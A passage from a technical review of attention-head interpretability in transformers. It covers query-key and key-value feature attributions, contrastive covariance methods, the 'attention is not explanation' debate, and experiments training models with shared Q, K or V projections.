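4. For the heads with the largest shares, expand the score into feature pairs, bias terms and error terms. If the model normalises the stream first, use a linear approximation of that step.
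5. List the terms by size and label the features.
6. Change a feature only in the query or key input of those heads and see whether the attention and the answer change.

The third step matters because a model has many heads that attend to the same token for different reasons. If a source feature f_s at position j contributes to a target feature f_t at position i, the share of a head is proportional to

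f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s · A_ij

where A_ij is its attention weight. Comparing only adjacent layers keeps this manageable, since the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

Luger and colleagues later applied the same attributions to more heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table sorts cases from both papers by how the query-side and key-side feature labels relate. The sorting is approximate because it relies on short descriptions of the features.

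| Relation | What the model is doing | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature | repeating "Aunt Mary Sue" | name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle |
| Same content in different features | repeating "Aunt Mary Sue" | this token is "Mary" | the previous token was "Mary" |
| Same content in different features | finding a rhyme | "ea" sound at the end of a line | line break after an "ee" sound |
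| Related content | linking a name to its title | first name | title before a name |
| Related content | checking the colour of a banana | yellow | banana |
| Related content | checking 18 + 5 = 23 | numbers at intervals of 5 | 5 |
| Related content | linking the two tokens of "1776" | this token is "776" | this token is "1" |
| Different content | finding the opposite of "small" | "opposite" | adjective |
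| Different content | answering a multiple-choice question | about to give an answer | correct answer |
| No query feature needed | answering a multiple-choice question | bias | correct answer |

Few pairs in this collection have the same feature on the query and key sides. Most combine a feature with a copied version of it, a related feature, or one that plays a complementary role. The researchers chose prompts that seemed interesting and heads that mattered on those prompts, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often heads match identical features.

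Several interventions support the labels. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key input at "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Changing less than half as many was enough when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

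In the banana example, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour is correct, and another group does so when it is incorrect. With the prompt "The color of a banana is yellow?", Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the query input of both groups. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish correct from incorrect sums, so yellow and banana are only one of the pairs they match.

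As with the French prompt, the two features occur at different tokens, so these experiments don't show that W_Q and W_K read different features. A shared dictionary makes it easy to compute the score with the features swapped, but the paper reports only the score in the original order.

In their one result about the weights themselves, Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive in the heads that respond to a fit and negative in the heads that respond to a mismatch. If W_Q and W_K read perpendicular subspaces, all these eigenvalues would be zero. Random subspaces would give some non-zero eigenvalues, but no consistent sign. So the queries and keys of these heads seem to read partly the same directions, matched with a positive sign in the fit heads and a negative sign in the mismatch heads.

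### Shared features that reduce attention

A head studied by Luger and colleagues shows negative matching more clearly. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each listing four cities from the named country and one foreign city. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then compared the residual stream with the head's queries and keys, subtracting the average over countries or cities in each case. In the stream, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. After the query and key projections, this mean was −0.47, while the mean between a country and cities in other countries was about zero. The size of the −0.47 cosine depends on the head's internal basis, but its sign doesn't.

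A natural interpretation is that both projections read which country a token belongs to, and the QK matrix gives a match a negative weight, so sharing this feature lowers attention. A reader who saw only that the query and key lists both contain "belongs to Italy" would probably predict that the match raises attention.

The attributions also explain some attention that looks random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to the "a" position from the name of a Zambian charity, so a label based on the tokens alone would not have included this reason. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

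Still, Luger and colleagues don't think they have explained the whole head. Many of the texts on which it is most active don't clearly fit this pattern.

### Contrastive covariance

A dictionary isn't necessary if the researcher already knows what to look for. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate one property at a time by comparing keys that match a query on that property with keys that don't:

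1. Choose a property, such as the category of an item.
2. For each query q, find a key k that matches it on this property and another that doesn't, keeping all other properties the same.
3. Average the matrix q kᵀ over the matching pairs and over the non-matching pairs.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where E stands for the average. Other properties contribute equally to both averages and cancel, so ΔC contains only the part of the relationship that is due to the chosen property. The singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives directions for the property in the queries and corresponding directions in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions the property occupies by counting how many singular values they need to account for 99% of ‖ΔC‖².

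The first test used a single attention head with a known solution. Its input was 16 item vectors, each containing two hidden codes and one of ten labels, plus a selector vector containing one item's codes. The head had to attend to that item and output its label. In most settings it reached 99% accuracy.

The method found the right number of dimensions for each code when both fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition and the method's estimates were too low. Swapping the recovered parts of two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size usually had a much smaller effect.

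The selector and the items used different random matrices to represent the same codes, so the head's queries and keys had to read different directions of the input to find the same content, as in an induction head. The method handles this case well because it doesn't require the property to have the same direction on the query and key sides.

### Categories and entity binding

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. In the other, the prompt describes nine objects in labelled boxes, and the model has to say which box contains a given object. A model can solve this second task by using the object's place in the order ("the third pair") or its identity ("the jam").

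| Property matched by query and key | Dimensions found in Llama |
|---|---|
| one category, such as fruit | 1 |
| place in the order of object-box pairs | usually 2 or 3 |
| identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 |

The one-dimensional result for categories may follow from the method. When the requested category is always fruit, the queries are similar. If their remaining variation is unrelated to the keys, ΔC is the outer product of the average query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average non-fruit key. This matrix has rank one however the head represents fruit. The result for order is more informative, because the same reasoning allows up to eight dimensions for nine places and the method found only two or three.

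Lee and colleagues tested the directions by swapping the relevant part of the keys between two tokens. Swapping the five-dimensional subspace that covers five categories moved a substantial part of the attention to an item of another category, much more than swapping a random subspace did. In the box task, swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The order directions also worked for objects that hadn't appeared in the queries used to find those directions.

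Neither experiment moved all the attention, so the heads must also use something else. Lee and colleagues can measure how much this contributes by splitting each query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and computing the score from each. In one example, the identity part contributed more than the order part, although it also had more dimensions. Any overlap between the two counts towards order, because they remove the order part first.

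### What a matching condition assumes

The design assumes that the query and the key contain the same property, since it defines the two groups by whether they match. Lee and colleagues' finding that queries and keys for fruit line up supports the claim that these heads match categories. It isn't evidence that heads generally match a property with itself, because the method didn't look for any other kind of match. The method would miss the pair of "opposite" and "adjective" in Claude 3.5 Haiku unless someone thought of that pair first and built the two groups around it.

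The method also compares the content of queries and keys, which can match even when their directions in the residual stream differ. To test whether the two projections read the same feature in the stricter sense, one could map the recovered query directions back to the residual stream through W_Qᵀ and the key directions through W_Kᵀ, then measure their overlap.

The method's units may also differ from the model's. In the artificial task, the head split each multi-dimensional code into independent parts when it had enough dimensions, and mixed the two codes when it didn't. The method still returned one subspace per code, because the researchers had defined the codes as the properties of interest. By contrast, a dictionary needs no hypothesis in advance, but may divide one property into many features.

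### Labelling a head by its pairs

Describing where a head attends requires listing pairs of query and key features. The previous-token head has almost the same features in its queries and keys, and only the pairs show that it attends one position back. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the query contains "this token is 'Mary'" and "name of an aunt or uncle", while the key contains "the previous token was 'Mary'" and "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath and colleagues found strong contributions from only two of the four possible pairs, the one joining the two "Mary" features and the one joining the two "aunt or uncle" features.

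Each pair needs a sign, because the same two features can increase attention in one head and reduce it in another. It also needs a comparison with other sources. Some key features belong on the list without a paired query feature, such as those for names and correct answers, which attract attention through the query's bias.

A few feature pairs from individual texts may not reveal a head's general rule. The head that links "776" to "1" attends strongly only for the years from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by trying every year, because the feature pairs did not show it.

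For some heads, the list could be very long but have a simple pattern. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also works on sentiment labels and dialogues, with different features each time. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the key projection, it ended up near other features that mark relevant content, although these are nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. Features on the query side grouped similarly. So the head may follow one general rule, attending from a token where the model is about to use some content to the token where that content is marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

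Even a complete list of feature pairs would describe only where a head attends. Wynroe and Sharkey found that in GPT-2 small, the name-mover head 10.0 and the copy-suppression head 10.7 had the same strongest pair when attending to names. But head 10.0 raises the probability of the name, while head 10.7 lowers it.

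## Keys against values: what draws attention and what is copied

Heads 10.0 and 10.7 have opposite effects, which shows that explaining a head also requires examining its values. Keys and values come from the same token, so a difference between the features they read can't be due to position.

### Splitting a head's output into features

When the destination i attends to the source j with weight A_ij, the head adds A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at i. Value attribution replaces x_j with its sum of dictionary features and measures how far each of them pushes the stream towards an output feature, which is a feature at the destination. If g is the direction of the output feature, then

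A_ij gᵀ W_O W_V x_j = Σ_b A_ij z_b(j) gᵀ W_O W_V f_b + terms for bias and error

Each term pairs one value feature at the source with one output feature at the destination. Kamath and colleagues used these terms to divide an influence among heads. HeadVis, the tool by Luger and colleagues, lists them alongside the query-key terms for any head and pair of tokens.

A source feature f_b therefore makes two contributions. With M for the QK matrix, and with all the features at the destination taken together, they are

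to the score: z_b(j) x_iᵀ M f_b

to the output: z_b(j) A_ij gᵀ W_O W_V f_b

The key and value contributions use the same dictionary, so one can rank the features at a token by each contribution and compare the rankings. But both contributions include the activation z_b(j), so a very active feature tends to rank high in both even if the key and value projections are unrelated. Dividing by z_b(j) removes this effect.

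A feature can contribute a lot through the values without affecting where the head attends. If it is equally active at every source, it adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The head still copies the feature in full, because the attention weights add up to 1.

The ranking for the output also depends on the choice of g, because a feature that has no effect on one output feature may be the main cause of another.

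### Cases with both sides

Luger and colleagues applied this to a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In one text, a line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". The word "gleam" hasn't occurred before, so ordinary induction can't explain what the head does there. From the second token of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The strongest features are:

- *query:* an "ea" sound at the end of a line
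- *key:* a line break after an "ee" sound
- *value:* this token is a line break
- *output:* the next token will be a line break

So the head uses the rhyme to predict that the line ends after "gleam", not to help the model find a rhyme. Luger and colleagues conclude that the matching is looser than in a literal induction head but the copying is the same. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes a similar division in models that fill in masked tokens, where the key matches a neighbouring token and the value copies the attended one.

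The evidence for the rhyme head is an attribution for one pair of tokens, and the four labels describe only the strongest features. Weaker value features could still encode the sound.

Kamath and colleagues describe other heads in the same model for which we know something about both the keys and the values. The last column of the table shows whether someone who knew only the key feature could predict what the head copies.

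| Task | Key side | Value side | Does the key feature predict what moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ending a rhyming line | line break after an "ee" sound | line break | yes |
| repeating "Aunt Sally" | name of an aunt or uncle | "Sally" | only that it is a name |
| answering a multiple-choice question | correct answer | "B" | only that it is an answer label |
| checking the colour of a banana | banana | general noun features and some "banana" features | partly |

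The multiple-choice case shows the difference between keys and values most clearly. The question is when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. By the time the relevant heads run, the "1945" token appears to carry both a "correct answer" feature and the letter "B", which earlier heads have copied there. The key reads the "correct answer" feature, and the value reads the letter. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening "correct answer" on the key side at option B and adding it at another option, and report that the results supported the mechanism. The "correct answer" feature can occur with any letter, so it can't determine which letter the model writes.

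In the banana example, the value-side features explain little about the model's answer. Both groups of heads take similar features from "banana". The group that responds to a correct colour turns them into a feature for plausible properties, and the other group turns them into a feature for statements that don't fit. Whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" therefore depends on which group attends, and only the query-key side explains that. Kamath and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly what the values of these heads read.

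### Rules that need keys and values to agree

If the same feature attracted attention and determined the output, short rules could summarise a head. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such rules from GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. A typical rule, "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", means that the output feature for "English" becomes active at "speaks" if a Canadian city appeared earlier.

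They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every head, and took the input features from an existing residual-stream dictionary with 24,576. For an output feature with encoder direction u, they defined two scores from the weights:

value score of feature k = f_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score of features q and k = f_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_k

Here u lies in the 64-dimensional space of the head's values, before the output matrix. The procedure for each output feature is then:

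1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores as key features.
2. For each, take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by how much a small change in each pair's attention score would affect the output feature on sample texts.
4. Predict that the output feature is active whenever the text contains one of the top pairs in the right order.

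One feature in the first layer fires on "then" after an earlier "If", and a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 rules describe most features well, although the rules work less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it.

The procedure assumes that features with high value scores also contribute most to the attention scores. Friedman and colleagues call this a simplification and note that the two sets of features can differ, but they didn't measure how often they agree. For example, if an output feature detects whether the previous word is an adjective, the head would find that word by its position, but the output would depend on its part of speech.

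The rules' success can't supply that missing evidence, because the list excludes any feature that draws a lot of attention but has a low value score. For each key feature on the list, the procedure also picks the best 100 of 24,576 query features, which would produce high attention scores even if W_K and W_V were unrelated.

Friedman and colleagues' search for distractors comes closest to measuring disagreement between keys and values. For each output feature, they took the key feature with the highest value score and its best query feature. They then looked for a distractor, which is another key feature with a higher attention score for the same query but a negative value score. The paper puts the share of first-layer features with a distractor at over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. It also reports distractors for a majority of features, with the share rising in later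 layers.

These shares should be compared with what chance would produce. The query feature is the best of 24,576 for its key feature, so if all the scores were independent random numbers, on average about one other key feature would score higher with that query feature, and it would have an even chance of a negative value score. The search would then find a distractor for one output feature in three. Real scores aren't independent, so a proper baseline would need random matrices, but the figures for the first layer are close to this rough estimate.

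Some distractors do have an effect. One feature fires at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to "://". If the address contains "twitter", that token takes attention away and the feature weakens. For this pair of key features, the scores are:

| Key feature | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The key projection responds more to "twitter" than to "://", but the value of "twitter" contributes almost nothing to this output feature. The value projection may read "twitter" just as strongly and send it to a different output feature. A distractor therefore shows a mismatch for one output, and the key and value projections could still read the same features overall. Measuring how much the projections disagree would require the total value strength, ‖W_O W_V f‖, or value scores for all of the head's output features.

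The tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 give an example of such a comparison. For one head, the 31 largest query-key entries involve 15 different key features, and the 31 largest value-output entries involve 16 different value features. No feature appears on both lists. With about 16,000 features, unrelated lists would hardly ever share one either, so the example shows only that the two projections have no strong tendency to share the features with the largest entries. Even that is uncertain, because exact matching would miss near-duplicates such as the feature labelled "punctuation marks" on one list and the feature for quotation marks and apostrophes on the other.

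### What a high attention weight leaves open

An attention map shows how much each token attends to each other token. A high weight means that the attended token's key matched the query better than most other keys did. The map doesn't show which of that token's features produced the match, or which ones the head then copied.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a partial remedy, which is to multiply the weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy:

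‖A_ij W_O W_V x_j‖

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.08 and 0.2, so the token with less attention contributes more. Attention sinks are tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them by this mismatch.

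The little that is copied from sinks can still affect a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the values of sinks point away from those of other tokens, and that setting them to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed what the heads produced. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also found slightly negative cosines between sinks and other tokens. Measuring only the length of a copied vector would miss such effects, because length contains no information about direction.

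In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) use a measure that includes direction to find heads that fetch an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few words. In their illustration, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the probability of "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower. Earlier methods would miss this head because they scored each head by whether it attends to the word that the model then writes.

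Gema and colleagues instead projected what a head copies from each token onto the direction that raises the logit of the correct answer. They then subtracted the average contribution of the rest of the text from that of the relevant passage. To test the resulting ranking of heads, they replaced the queries of the top heads with average queries and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads in this way lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while using the best of the earlier rankings lowered it only to 0.292.

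Part of that advantage comes from the subtraction rather than the value side. Gema and colleagues checked this with a version that keeps the subtraction but uses only attention weights. The table gives the score remaining after disabling heads.

| Model | Heads disabled | Ranked by contribution to the answer | Ranked by attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
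| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

In two other models, the rankings did about equally well. Attention weights are therefore often a good guide to which heads matter, but they fail badly in some models, and ranking by contribution fails badly in at least one. A high rank by contribution also doesn't mean that a head is important on its own. Only two of the top ten heads by contribution in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten when heads were causally tested one at a time.

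The score doesn't identify the value features either. In the illustration, an earlier head might have copied "Yuki" to the "Eiffel Tower" token, just as the letter "B" reached "1945". Or the OV matrix might turn a different feature into "Yuki". Value attribution could distinguish these cases.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The question of what attention weights explain predates most research on transformer heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied bidirectional recurrent networks that produce a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

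Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. The rank correlation between attention and the gradient-based measure averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but very different weights that focused on "was" gave practically the same prediction.

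Critics replied later that year that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued for testing the whole model instead of changing the attention weights after training. When they could train models to use misleading weights, those weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention predicts a word's importance noisily, and that gradients with respect to the attention weights often predict it better.

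A difference between key and value projections can't have caused the results of Jain and Wallace, because their models had no separate value projection. The same vector h_t went into both the score and the average. With α_t for the attention weights and θ for the weights of the output layer, the prediction depends on

θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

If θ · h_t is similar for all words, any weights give about the same prediction. This can easily happen in a recurrent network, which spreads information from each word to its neighbours. In line with this, Jain and Wallace found much higher correlations, between 0.48 and 0.84, with a simpler network that processes each word separately.

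The formula also suggests why gradients do better. The gradient with respect to α_t is proportional to θ · h_t, so it reflects how attending to word t would change the output, which the attention weight leaves out.

Key-value asymmetry affects a different inference, from "the model attended to this word" to "the model used what this word means". Both tests by Jain and Wallace concern whole words, so a transformer could pass them even if this inference is wrong. In the multiple-choice example, every measure might rank "1945" as the most important token, although what the head copies from it is the letter "B".

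### When key and value features occur together

A defender of attention maps can reply that the distinction often makes no practical difference. The rhyme head's key feature occurs only on line breaks, so knowing that feature is enough to predict that the head copies a line break. If key and value features usually occur on the same tokens, a label based on the key will often be good enough.

Jermyn and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that what draws attention is related to what is copied. They trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with features that each learn both what to move and which mixture of the layer's attention patterns to use. Ordinary sparse-autoencoder features moved through the same heads were mostly harder to interpret, and at most levels of sparsity they were either no more accurate or substantially less accurate. They should have worked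 just as well if the reason for attending had nothing to do with the content. Bushnaq and colleagues, who split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, also found that certain parts of a layer's value matrix tend to matter on the same texts as certain parts of its key matrix.

However, Jermyn and colleagues also found clusters of features, including many for induction, that have nearly the same attention pattern but move different information. One reason for attending can therefore be paired with many different contents. A link between attention and content also doesn't require the key and value projections to read the same direction, because two features that occur together would produce the same link.

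Telling these apart takes a test that separates the features. Let f_K be the feature that draws attention and f_V the feature that the head copies, both of length 1. The weights provide a first check, because one can compute how strongly the OV matrix responds to f_K alone. But related features often point in similar directions. If the cosine between them is 0.5 and the OV matrix reads only f_V, it will still respond to f_K half as strongly as to f_V. It is therefore necessary to remove the shared part first and use

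f_K − (f_K · f_V) f_V

If the OV matrix responds to this remainder no more than to unrelated features of the same length, the values don't read f_K separately from f_V.

The second check is causal:

1. Remove f_K from the key input only, and measure the change in attention.
2. Restore the key input and hold the attention weights fixed. Remove the remainder of f_K from the value input only, and measure the change in the output.
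3. Repeat the second step with f_V, and with control features of the same size.

If only f_V matters in the value input, the two features just occur together. If the remainder of f_K also matters, the key and value projections both read it. Kamath and colleagues carried out the first step for "name of an aunt or uncle" at the "Sally" token, and the model stopped repeating the name. The second step would show whether the heads also copy the information that Sally is an aunt. In models that use one matrix for both keys and values, both read the same subspace, but a head can still use different features within it for matching and copying.

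For ordinary text, it may be enough to count how often f_V is active at the tokens the head attends to because of f_K. The distinction matters when someone edits the model. Deleting "correct answer" from the stream at "1945" would make the heads attend less to that token, but any other head that attends to the token could still read the letter "B" there.

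## Training models with shared or restricted projections

The models described so far had three projections that were free to differ. Another way to test whether the difference matters is to train a model in which two of the matrices must stay equal and compare it with a standard model trained on the same data. If the restricted model does almost as well, separate reads weren't necessary for that performance. If it does much worse, the separation was probably useful, although the restricted model also has fewer parameters. This restriction keeps the matrices equal throughout training, whereas symmetric initialisation only makes them equal at the start.

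### Language models with fewer projections

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, compared standard attention with three restricted versions:

- *K=V:* The head averages its keys instead of separate values.
- *Q=K:* The score is the dot product of two keys, k_i · k_j, and the values stay separate.
- *Q=K=V:* One matrix does all three jobs.

The output matrix W_O stays separate in every version. Kayyam and colleagues skipped the remaining combination, Q=V, as the least natural one to study.

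They trained language models with 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens of text. They also combined K=V with two existing designs in which several heads share their key and value matrices. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

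| Version | 300M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.11 | 5.004 |
| K=V | 5.27 | 5.128 |
| Q=K | 5.36 | – |
| Q=K=V | 6.41 | – |
| Groups of heads share keys and values | 5.15 | 5.030 |
| The same, with K=V | 5.32 | 5.158 |
| All heads share one key and one value matrix | 5.19 | 5.057 |
| The same, with K=V | 5.36 | 5.212 |

At 300 million parameters, perplexity rose by 3.1% with K=V, 4.9% with Q=K and 25.4% with Q=K=V. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs for the language models, so the gap between K=V and Q=K could partly be due to chance. The increase with K=V itself seems reliable, because perplexity rose by 2.5% to 3.3% in all six of the table's comparisons between separate and reused keys.

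The K=V model's higher perplexity is probably not due to its having fewer parameters. In that model, each head has its own matrix that serves as both the key and the value projection. A model in which all heads share one key matrix and a different value matrix has even fewer parameters, yet its perplexity is lower at both sizes. Using different matrices for keys and values therefore helps, though using the same one raises perplexity only modestly.

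Kayyam and colleagues also report that K=V lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by only 0.41 percentage points, from 36.40% to 35.99%. This is weak evidence because guessing would score about 35%, so the models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Models with a perplexity near 5 would normally score much higher, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

### Lists and images

The tests on lists of digits used small encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. The models had to reverse a list, sort it, swap its two halves, subtract each digit from 9, or copy it. The table shows the share of correct digits, averaged over many model sizes and list lengths.

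| Version | Reverse | Sort | Swap | Subtract | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.529 | 0.753 | 0.524 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| K=V | 0.510 | 0.747 | 0.511 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Q=K | 0.475 | 0.691 | 0.471 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Q=K=V | 0.295 | 0.671 | 0.307 | 0.991 | 0.992 |

Subtracting and copying don't require information from other positions, so every version solves them. The versions differ on tasks that require a digit from another position. Each model trained for only two epochs (passes through the training data), and even the standard version got barely half of the digits right when reversing. The scores therefore partly measure how fast each version learns.

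On image tasks, the restrictions did not lower average accuracy. Across four classification datasets and a test of finding the odd image out, it was 0.758 for the standard version, 0.759 for K=V, 0.766 for Q=K and 0.763 for Q=K=V. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Q=K=V did best, with 0.381 against 0.331 for the standard version, though each version was run only once. A shared query–key matrix matches each feature with itself, and heads that group similar patches can work this way. Pan and colleagues found that attention to similar patches is common in the early layers of vision transformers.

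### Does Q=K break directionality?

With Q=K, the score between two tokens is the same in both directions. Kayyam and colleagues say this symmetry hurts performance because it breaks the directionality that sequences require.

This can't explain the results on reversing and swapping, because both tasks need a symmetric pattern. In a reversed list of ten, the first position has to attend to the tenth and the tenth to the first. Swapping the halves of a list also requires pairs of positions to attend to each other.

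The real obstacle is that a token always matches itself. Suppose that tokens i and j should each attend more to the other than to themselves. Then

k_i · k_j > k_i · k_i and k_i · k_j > k_j · k_j

Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to one side gives ‖k_i − k_j‖² < 0, which is impossible. The best a single head can do is make the two keys equal, so that each token divides its attention evenly between itself and its partner. Kayyam and colleagues' attention maps fit this. On the reversal task, the standard model attends along one diagonal, from each position to its mirror image, while the Q=K model attends along both diagonals in an X shape. Later layers can partly undo this mixing, because the residual stream still contains the token's own digit.

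Q=K=V probably does worse for a related reason. When the values have their own matrix, the shared query–key matrix can read position alone. A single matrix must also read the digit so that the head can copy it, and this raises the attention scores between equal digits wherever they are.

Kayyam and colleagues also tried adding a position signal to the scores. It combines each score with a fixed pattern for the pair of positions and then takes a learned weighted sum, which works out as

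new score = a (k_i · k_j) + b_ij

where a is a learned number and b_ij depends only on the two positions. This raised the average of Q=K over the five list tasks from 0.724 to 0.761, slightly above the standard version's 0.758. The queries and keys still read exactly the same features. A bias that depends only on position was enough to make up the loss.

In language models, the argument about direction is even weaker. The causal mask lets a later token attend to an earlier one but never the reverse, so the model uses only one of the two equal scores. Kayyam and colleagues say they didn't add the position signal to their language models because the mask already enforces asymmetry. Yet in their conclusion they attribute the 4.9% to broken directionality.

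Self-matching is a better candidate here too. For token i to attend more to an earlier token j than to itself, k_i · k_j must exceed ‖k_i‖², which requires k_j to be longer than k_i. A previous-token head would therefore need keys that get shorter at every step through the text. An induction head has a further problem, because one matrix has to map "this token is A" and "the previous token was A" to matching vectors. The second A then also matches the first A, since both tokens are A.

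Kayyam and colleagues' models use learned position embeddings, but rotary encoding wouldn't remove these restrictions. It rotates a token's query and key by the same angle, so if the two are equal before the rotation, they stay equal and keep the same length.

### Do keys and values occupy similar spaces?

Kayyam and colleagues argue that K=V loses little quality because keys and values can occupy similar representational spaces. Besides the small loss itself, they cite measurements from their ordinary trained models. They report a cosine of 0.73 between the key and value matrices, compared with 0.42 and 0.31 between a third matrix and each of these two. The paper calls the third matrix "O" but appears to mean the query matrix. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a matrix uses, was 687 for keys and 702 for values, out of 1,024.

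These numbers don't establish that keys and values read the same features. The paper doesn't say how it computed the cosine, and the two obvious methods both have problems:

- *Comparing the entries of W_K and W_V* depends on the internal bases of the keys and the values, which are separate. It would be surprising for training to line them up well enough to reach 0.73.
- *Comparing W_KᵀW_K with W_VᵀW_V* has a high chance level for matrices that cover a whole layer. The formula of Bushnaq and colleagues gives 1024/2049, or 0.50, for unrelated random matrices of this size. The value of 0.73 would then be above chance, while 0.42 and 0.31 would be below it.

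Similar effective ranks say even less, because two unrelated matrices can use the same number of dimensions.

Other evidence suggests that keys and values differ in ordinary models. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the key subspaces of different heads in a layer become much more aligned during training, while their value subspaces stay nearly perpendicular. If W_K and W_V read the same subspace in every head, the overlap between heads would be the same for both. Replacing half of the key heads in Llama 3.1 8B with linear predictions from other heads lowered average accuracy on a maths benchmark by 1.97 points, while doing the same for values lowered it by 4.30 points.

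The training result supports the claim that keys and values can share a matrix with a small loss in performance, but it doesn't show that they read the same features when they have separate matrices.

### How a tied head can keep matching and copying apart

Even with K=V, a head can match on one feature and copy another. Take an idealised induction head with two dimensions, and let

- g be the direction for "the previous token was A",
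- f be the direction for "this token is B",
- h be the direction for "this token is A",
- u be the direction that raises the probability of B.

The shared matrix has rows gᵀ and fᵀ, so each key, which is also the value, contains both facts about the source. The query matrix has rows hᵀ and 0, so queries ignore the second number. The output matrix has columns 0 and u, so it ignores the first. The head's two products are then

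W_Qᵀ W_K = h gᵀ, W_O W_V = u fᵀ

The head attends because of g and copies f, just as it would with separate matrices, but it needs two dimensions where a standard head would need one.

Apart from position encoding, the same construction lets a K=V head with 128 dimensions reproduce any standard head with 64, by stacking the old W_K on top of the old W_V. No similar construction works for Q=K, because no other matrix comes between the query and the key, and WᵀW is symmetric however large W is. This may explain why Q=K hurts performance more than K=V, without assuming that keys and values are naturally alike.

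Earlier layers can also do part of the separation by writing the feature that a later head needs for matching into a direction that the head's shared matrix already reads. Kayyam and colleagues don't report what the heads in their K=V models read, so it's unclear how much these models rely on either method.

How much tying hurts performance may also depend on how the model is trained. *Keyless Attention* (2026) removes the key matrix and compares queries with values through an additional matrix, which combines with W_Q into a single query matrix after training. The finished head is therefore a K=V head, but the paper reports that it matches the perplexity of standard attention. Part of the 3.1% might come from the difficulty of training a tied head rather than from a limit on what it can compute.

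### Values that don't read the context

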